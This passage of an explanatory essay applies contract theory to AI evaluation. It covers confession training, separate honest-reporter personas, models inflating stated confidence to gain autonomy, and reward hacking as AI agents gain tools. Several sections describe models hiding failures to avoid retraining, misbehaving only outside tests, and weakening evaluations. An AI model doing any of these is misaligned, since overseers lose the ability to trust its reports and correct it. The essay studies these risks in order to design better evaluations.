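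According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. If so, better incentives won't prevent them. The model also sometimes confessed to failures that hadn't happened.

The promise not to punish confessions covers only the reward for the answer. A developer would gain little from collecting confessions it never acted on. But if it uses them to decide which models to restrict or retrain, a model that can predict this has an incentive not to confess, much as a Soviet factory manager had an incentive to hide capacity that would raise next year's target.

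OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept, and it tested its own model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises some related results. In one study, models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more willing to admit hidden goals. Anthropic found that training a model to be more honest in ordinary chat could improve its reports about itself. These results suggest that honesty can carry over from one setting to another, but the studies used different methods and don't replicate OpenAI's experiment.

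*Split Personality Training* proposes training the honest reporter as a separate persona, using a small set of added weights that the developer switches off while the model writes its ordinary answers. Developers can then make the reporter as suspicious as they like without changing how the model behaves for users.

### When confidence earns autonomy

A developer might let an AI model act without human approval whenever it reports that it is likely to succeed. A stated probability is easier to fake than a demonstrated ability, because the model can report a higher number. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that no model can be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous if some tasks are beyond its reliable ability. They call a model calibrated if the confidence it reports on each task equals its true chance of success.

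Suppose the model may act alone if it reports at least 70% confidence. Training penalises it by the squared difference between its reported confidence and its true chance of success, as a proper scoring rule would on average, and gives it a reward of 0.04 each time it gets approval to act alone. If its true chance is 60%, reporting 70% brings a penalty of 0.01 and a reward of 0.04, so it exaggerates. If its true chance is 40%, the penalty would be 0.09, so it reports 40% and asks for help. In general, the model exaggerates when the reward for approval is greater than the squared difference between its true chance and the threshold.

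The three-way impossibility follows almost directly from the definitions. Full autonomy means that the evaluator approves every task, but the evaluator rejects any task whose reported chance of success is below 70%. A model that attempts a task with a 60% chance of success and says so will not get approval. It can ask permission, exaggerate, or switch to an easier version of the task, and each choice gives up one of the three goals. A developer may be quite content with the model asking permission. The more useful finding is how much rewarding approval encourages the model to exaggerate.

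The evaluator can also approve the right tasks when models exaggerate by raising the threshold, as with the stricter pass mark for safety devices. If the threshold rises from 70% to 90%, models with a true chance of at least 70% would be willing to claim 90%, because the penalty would be at most 0.04. For models with a lower chance, the penalty would be too large to make the claim worthwhile.

Here too, the threshold has to be higher than the claims it is meant to screen out, and it can't go above 100%. If the reward for approval were 0.16 instead of 0.04, a model with a 60% chance would be willing to claim 100%, and no threshold could screen it out. Lovén and colleagues also assume that approval is worth the same on every task. If it is worth more to the model on some tasks than on others, a single threshold may not work.

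The conflict depends on the definition of calibration. Most tests check only whether a model succeeds on about 75% of the tasks for which it reports a 75% chance of success. Suppose a model has a 60% chance on half its tasks and a 90% chance on the rest. It could report 75% every time, pass such a test and get approval for every task. This weaker definition removes the impossibility, but the reports lose their value because they no longer distinguish the risky tasks from the safe ones.

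It also matters whether the part of the system that reports confidence is rewarded for approval. A developer could train a separate critic only on accuracy and use its estimate of the model's chance of success to decide whether the model may act. Like the centrally paid auditors in Gujarat, the critic would not be rewarded for approval. But its estimates have to be accurate, and errors near the threshold will let some risky tasks through.

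Training may not find a lie that would benefit the model either. In the example, a model that moves its report from 60% to 61% receives a small penalty and still doesn't get approval, so a training process that makes only tiny changes could leave it honest. If reports vary enough at random, some will cross the threshold by chance and training will reinforce them. Lovén and colleagues prove that training then pushes reports upward from the truth for certain patterns of random variation, including the bell curve. They also give patterns for which training leaves honest reports unchanged or pushes them down.

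Their experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it didn't train a model. They had a small open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-7B, produce up to 32 answers to each of 100 questions, and measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave to its own words. A formula then selected one answer to each question, rewarding both accurate confidence and confidence that reached a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, 65.8% of the selected answers to the harder questions had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% without selection. The strongest bonus for reaching the threshold raised the squared error of the confidence measure by 41%.

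The results were similar for two other small models. But a formula that rewards answers above a threshold will pick more of those answers, so the experiment confirms only that this selection rule has the predicted effect. It does not show that models learn to exaggerate when trained with similar rewards.

Evaluators could look for exaggeration by comparing a model's stated confidence with its actual success rate, but small exaggerations take a lot of data to detect. According to the bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 600 checked tasks are enough to detect a ten-percentage-point exaggeration with a 5% risk of error either way. A two-point exaggeration could take 15,000 tasks.

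### Do models have preferences that incentives can act on?

All these methods assume that a model responds consistently to rewards or permissions. A sceptic can object that a language model has no settled preferences. Its choices may change with the wording of a prompt, and talk of what it "wants" may explain nothing.

Bergemann and colleagues reply that economists design incentives for people without understanding how the brain produces choices. They offer three ways to interpret an AI model's preferences. Preferences may literally be whatever behaviour training has reinforced. They may be a compact description of consistent choices, with no claim about what happens inside the model. Or they may be an ideal that future systems will approach, because a system with incoherent preferences would lose in competitive markets.

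Some evidence supports the second interpretation. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT's choices often passed standard tests of economic consistency. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models chose more consistently between pairs of options. For example, a larger model that preferred A to B and B to C was more likely to also prefer A to C. The third interpretation is a prediction, so it can't justify applying the theory to current models.

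Bergemann and colleagues accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and say their results can be read as applying to a given prompt. This answers the objection in theory, but in practice an evaluator tests a model with one set of prompts, and users then write millions of others. If the model's bias changes with the wording, a cap that suits the test may be too loose or too strict in use.

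Selection can also make a model act strategically. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers tried to prevent fast reproduction by checking the rate at particular times. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly during the checks and quickly the rest of the time. Some weeds have also come to look like crops because farmers pulled up the ones that didn't. If developers keep retraining or discarding models that misbehave in tests, they could select models that misbehave only outside tests.

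The objection is therefore more serious for some methods than for others. Confession training reinforces certain reports, so it doesn't require the model to take later consequences into account. A permission rule announced after training affects the model's score only if the model does take the consequences into account, or if earlier training or selection has made it behave as though it did.

Evaluators can partly check whether incentives affect a particular model's results by varying what they tell it about the consequences of a high score. If the results change, evaluators should take incentives into account when designing the evaluation. If they don't change, the consequences may not affect the model's behaviour, or the model may have detected that the comparison was another test.

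## What can be guaranteed when the evaluator cannot list what the agent might do?

An evaluator that can't foresee every way of gaming can still guarantee itself a minimum gain if it can measure the target outcome directly and pays the agent a fixed share of it. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studies an evaluator that knows some of the actions an agent can take and suspects there are others. The evaluator assigns no probabilities to the unknown actions and judges each contract by its worst possible result.

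### Paying a share of the output

Suppose the telephone company hires a contractor to win back lost customers, and can see exactly how much profit he brings in. It knows one method he could use, which brings in y = £100 on average and costs him c = £25. He may know other methods, including ones that take little effort. The company offers him a share α of the profit, and he uses whichever method earns him the most after his costs.

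He could always use the known method and expect to earn αy − c. If he prefers another method, with average profit Y and cost C, then αY − C must be at least αy − c. Costs can't be negative, so Y is at least y − c/α. The company keeps the remaining share of the profit, so its expected gain is at least

(1 − α)(y − c/α)

This is greatest at α = √(c/y), where it equals (√y − √c)². Here the best share is one half, which guarantees £25:

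| Contractor's share | Least profit he would bring in | Company's guaranteed gain | Company's gain if he uses the known method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | £0 | £0 | £75 |
| 40% | £37.50 | £22.50 | £60 |
| 50% | £50 | £25 | £50 |
| 75% | £66.67 | £16.67 | £25 |

A company that was sure the contractor had no other method would offer him 25% and keep £75. But he would only break even, so he would switch to any free shortcut that brought in a few pounds. If his share is 50%, the known method earns him £25. He would take a free shortcut that brought in £60, because it earns him £30, but he would refuse one that brought in £40. He would refuse any shortcut that left the company with less than £25, because he would earn less than £25 from it too.

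Carroll proves that no other single contract gives a better guarantee. An example from Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, helps to show why. An agent can do nothing, work at a cost of 1, or work hard at a cost of 2. Doing nothing produces nothing. Ordinary work produces a result worth 1 or 7 with equal chances, and hard work produces a 7 five times out of six and a 1 otherwise. If these are the only options, the evaluator does best to pay 3 for a 7 and nothing for a 1:

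| Contract | Evaluator's gain if the list of actions is complete | Guaranteed gain if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 3 for a result worth 7 | 3.50 | 0.67 |
| Pay a 50% share | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Pay a 58% share | 2.54 | 1.07 |

The first contract leaves the agent an expected payoff of 0.5. The agent would earn more than that from a free trick that produced a 7 slightly more than one time in six and nothing otherwise. Under either of the other contracts, the agent would reject the trick.

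Asking the agent what else it can do doesn't improve the guarantee. Carroll shows that a menu of contracts, from which each kind of agent picks its favourite, guarantees no more than a single contract. But Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, finds that choosing the share at random does help. Suppose the company tosses a coin to choose between a 40% and a 60% share, and tells the contractor the result before he starts. The worst shortcut for a 40% share brings in £37.50, but a contractor on 60% would refuse it and use the known method. The worst case across both shares is a free shortcut that brings in £58.33, which leaves the company with about £29.17 on average instead of £25. This assumes that the toss doesn't affect which methods the contractor has. If it did, the company could count on only £22.50 when the share is 40% and £23.33 when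 it is 60%.

### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that the company can't charge the contractor. If he could pay in advance, the company could sell him the whole project for £75 and let him keep all the profit.

It also assumes that bad methods bring him no large benefit beyond what the company pays him. Suppose some unknown method would let him sell customers' data for up to £11. The company should then treat the known method as costing £36, so the best share rises to 60% and the guarantee falls to £16. If he could gain £75 or more this way, no contract would guarantee the company anything. Carroll accepts that the model doesn't suit cases where an agent might steal all the output.

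For gaming, the most important condition is that pay depends on the target outcome. Suppose the company can't see profit and pays £0.50 for each customer who signs up. The known method produces 100 sign-ups and lets the contractor earn £25 honestly. By the same reasoning as before, the company is guaranteed at least 50 sign-ups, but it has no guarantee about profit. If the contractor can invent 100 customers at no cost, he earns £50 and the company loses £50.

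The company could recover some protection if it knew that sign-ups brought in an average profit of at least £0.64 each, however he obtained them. The best rate would then be £0.40, with a guarantee of £9. If the known minimum were below £0.25, the company would have no guarantee. But to know such a minimum, the company must already have ruled out the worst ways of gaming.

Carroll also considers contracts that use measurements besides output. If the evaluator knows how these measurements limit the agent's possible costs, the best contract bases pay on a weighted sum of them, which must still include output.

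This condition also matters when paying for AI agents. Dütting and colleagues suggest that a brand could pay for an AI marketing agent according to profit or audience engagement, instead of by subscription or the amount of text it processes. A share of profit could carry this kind of guarantee if whoever receives the money also controls how the agent behaves. Payment for engagement could not carry it, because an agent may attract an audience that never buys anything.

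### When a contract gives something away

A contract that pays a share of output mentions no particular action, so the agent learns nothing about possible tricks by reading it, but a more detailed contract can reveal a lot. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) models a buyer and a seller who know that a standard design may be wrong for the buyer but must make an effort to find a better one. Naming the better design is an "eye-opener", because the description alone shows that the standard one is wrong, so whoever discovers it can't charge the other side for the discovery.

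Suppose the right software is worth £100 to the buyer and costs the seller £40 to make, and the two always split their gains equally. Both think there is a 20% chance that the standard design is wrong. If it is, the software is worth £40 less until the seller fixes it, which costs £10. They would agree on a price of £70 for a design they knew was right, but £66 for the standard one because of the risk.

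A seller who privately knows that the design is wrong makes £30 by saying so, but £41 by keeping quiet, with £26 coming from the original sale and £15 from the repair. The buyer has the opposite interest, gaining £30 by speaking up and only £9 by staying silent. The seller would speak up if the repair cost £35, because the repair would then add only £2.50 in profit, less than the £4 discount for risk.

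If the evaluator is the buyer, it can't rely on the agent to point out a faulty specification, particularly when the agent can charge for correcting it later, so it has reason to look for faults itself. Tirole shows that it may look too hard, because part of what it saves is money it would otherwise have paid the agent, and the two together gain nothing from that part. This argument is weaker for a safety test, where a missed fault may harm people outside the contract.

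Sometimes the evaluator knows more than the agent and has to decide what the contract should mention. If the company says it will cut an operator's pay when a caller complains to the regulator, an operator who had never thought of such complaints may want more pay for the risk. But the complaints also give the company information about her work. Auster (2013) finds that the best contract mentions events that are unlikely but highly informative about the agent's effort.

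Von Thadden and Zhao (2012) study agents who don't know all the actions open to them. Telling an agent about more actions lets the evaluator ask for a better one, but the evaluator may then have to pay more to make that action the agent's best choice. The best contracts inform unaware agents if there are few of them and leave them unaware if there are many. A rule that bans a particular trick has a similar drawback, since it makes every agent aware of the trick.

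An agent that knows more than the evaluator also chooses what to mention. In *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021), a financial expert tells an investor about every possible state of the world if the investor already knows of many, but otherwise about only some or none. An evaluator that starts out knowing little may therefore learn little. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* finds that disclosure also depends on which agents the evaluator has overlooked. The evaluator learns about all the high-cost ones, but not about some of the low-cost ones. This resembles Wang and colleagues' result that agents gain by revealing what makes a task hard.

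Auster and Pavoni (2023) give conditions under which an agent hides useful options to limit the evaluator's interference and keep a larger information rent. Renegotiation can help, because the agent can later propose an action that the evaluator couldn't have described in the contract. The evaluator also learns something about the circumstances from the proposal, though with limited awareness it can interpret the proposal only roughly.

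### Do more tools lead to more gaming?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that gaming gets worse as AI agents gain tools, such as web browsers and databases, because the ways to combine tools multiply faster than the checks on them. Their argument starts from five axioms:

1. The quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and brevity.
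2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than the work.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to spend.
5. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does a fixed fraction of all pairs of tools.

The paper concludes from its first four assumptions that the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation leaves out. It acknowledges that this applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask result to AI. The conclusion needs a further assumption about behaviour, under which the evaluation rewards some dimensions and ignores the rest.

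The axioms alone don't imply this, because the second allows any kind of score, including a single number that weights every dimension correctly. The contractor's profit was such a score, so he had no reason to neglect anything that affected it. Wang and Huang object that a single score controls only one direction of improvement, but that is enough if the direction is right. The result is still useful because evaluators of AI agents seldom have such a score.

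The claim about tools depends on the fifth axiom and an assumption about budgets. If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions and a hundred create at least 5,050. An evaluator that can run five checks per tool, each covering one dimension, could cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

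They defend the assumption about budgets by pointing out that adding a hundredth tool takes little work, while checking how it works with the other 99 takes much more. This argument is plausible but isn't a proof. Coverage need not collapse if one test can check many combinations at once, or if each tool interacts with only a few others. A developer could limit these interactions by restricting which tools an agent may use together.

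The next step, from falling coverage to worse gaming, does not follow. Wang and Huang write that distortion rises as coverage falls, and cite their first result for this, but that result only compares an incomplete evaluation with the ideal. A simple case of their own model contradicts the claim. Let every dimension be equally valuable, let quality on each be the square root of the effort spent on it, and let measured dimensions count twice as much to the agent as unmeasured ones:

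| Share of dimensions measured | Value lost compared with the best use of effort |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 33% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0% | 0% |

The loss disappears at the bottom of the table because the agent in this model always spends all its effort and, when nothing is evaluated, divides it exactly as the evaluator would like. Real agents may not behave this way, and the loss could grow if developers attached ever larger rewards to the few dimensions they measured. But modeling either possibility would require an assumption that isn't in the proof.

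Wang and Huang further conjecture that, above some level of capability, an agent starts to spend effort on weakening the evaluation, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess. They also conjecture that making the agent more capable could then leave the evaluator worse off over some range of capability. Both conjectures assume that an evaluation's coverage never grows as the agent becomes more capable, and the proof of the first is incomplete.

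The paper leaves experiments to future work but proposes a useful one: giving the same model tool sets of different sizes and assessing the qualities of its work that the evaluation does not measure. If those qualities got worse as the tool set grew, that would be direct evidence for the link between tools and gaming that the proof fails to establish.
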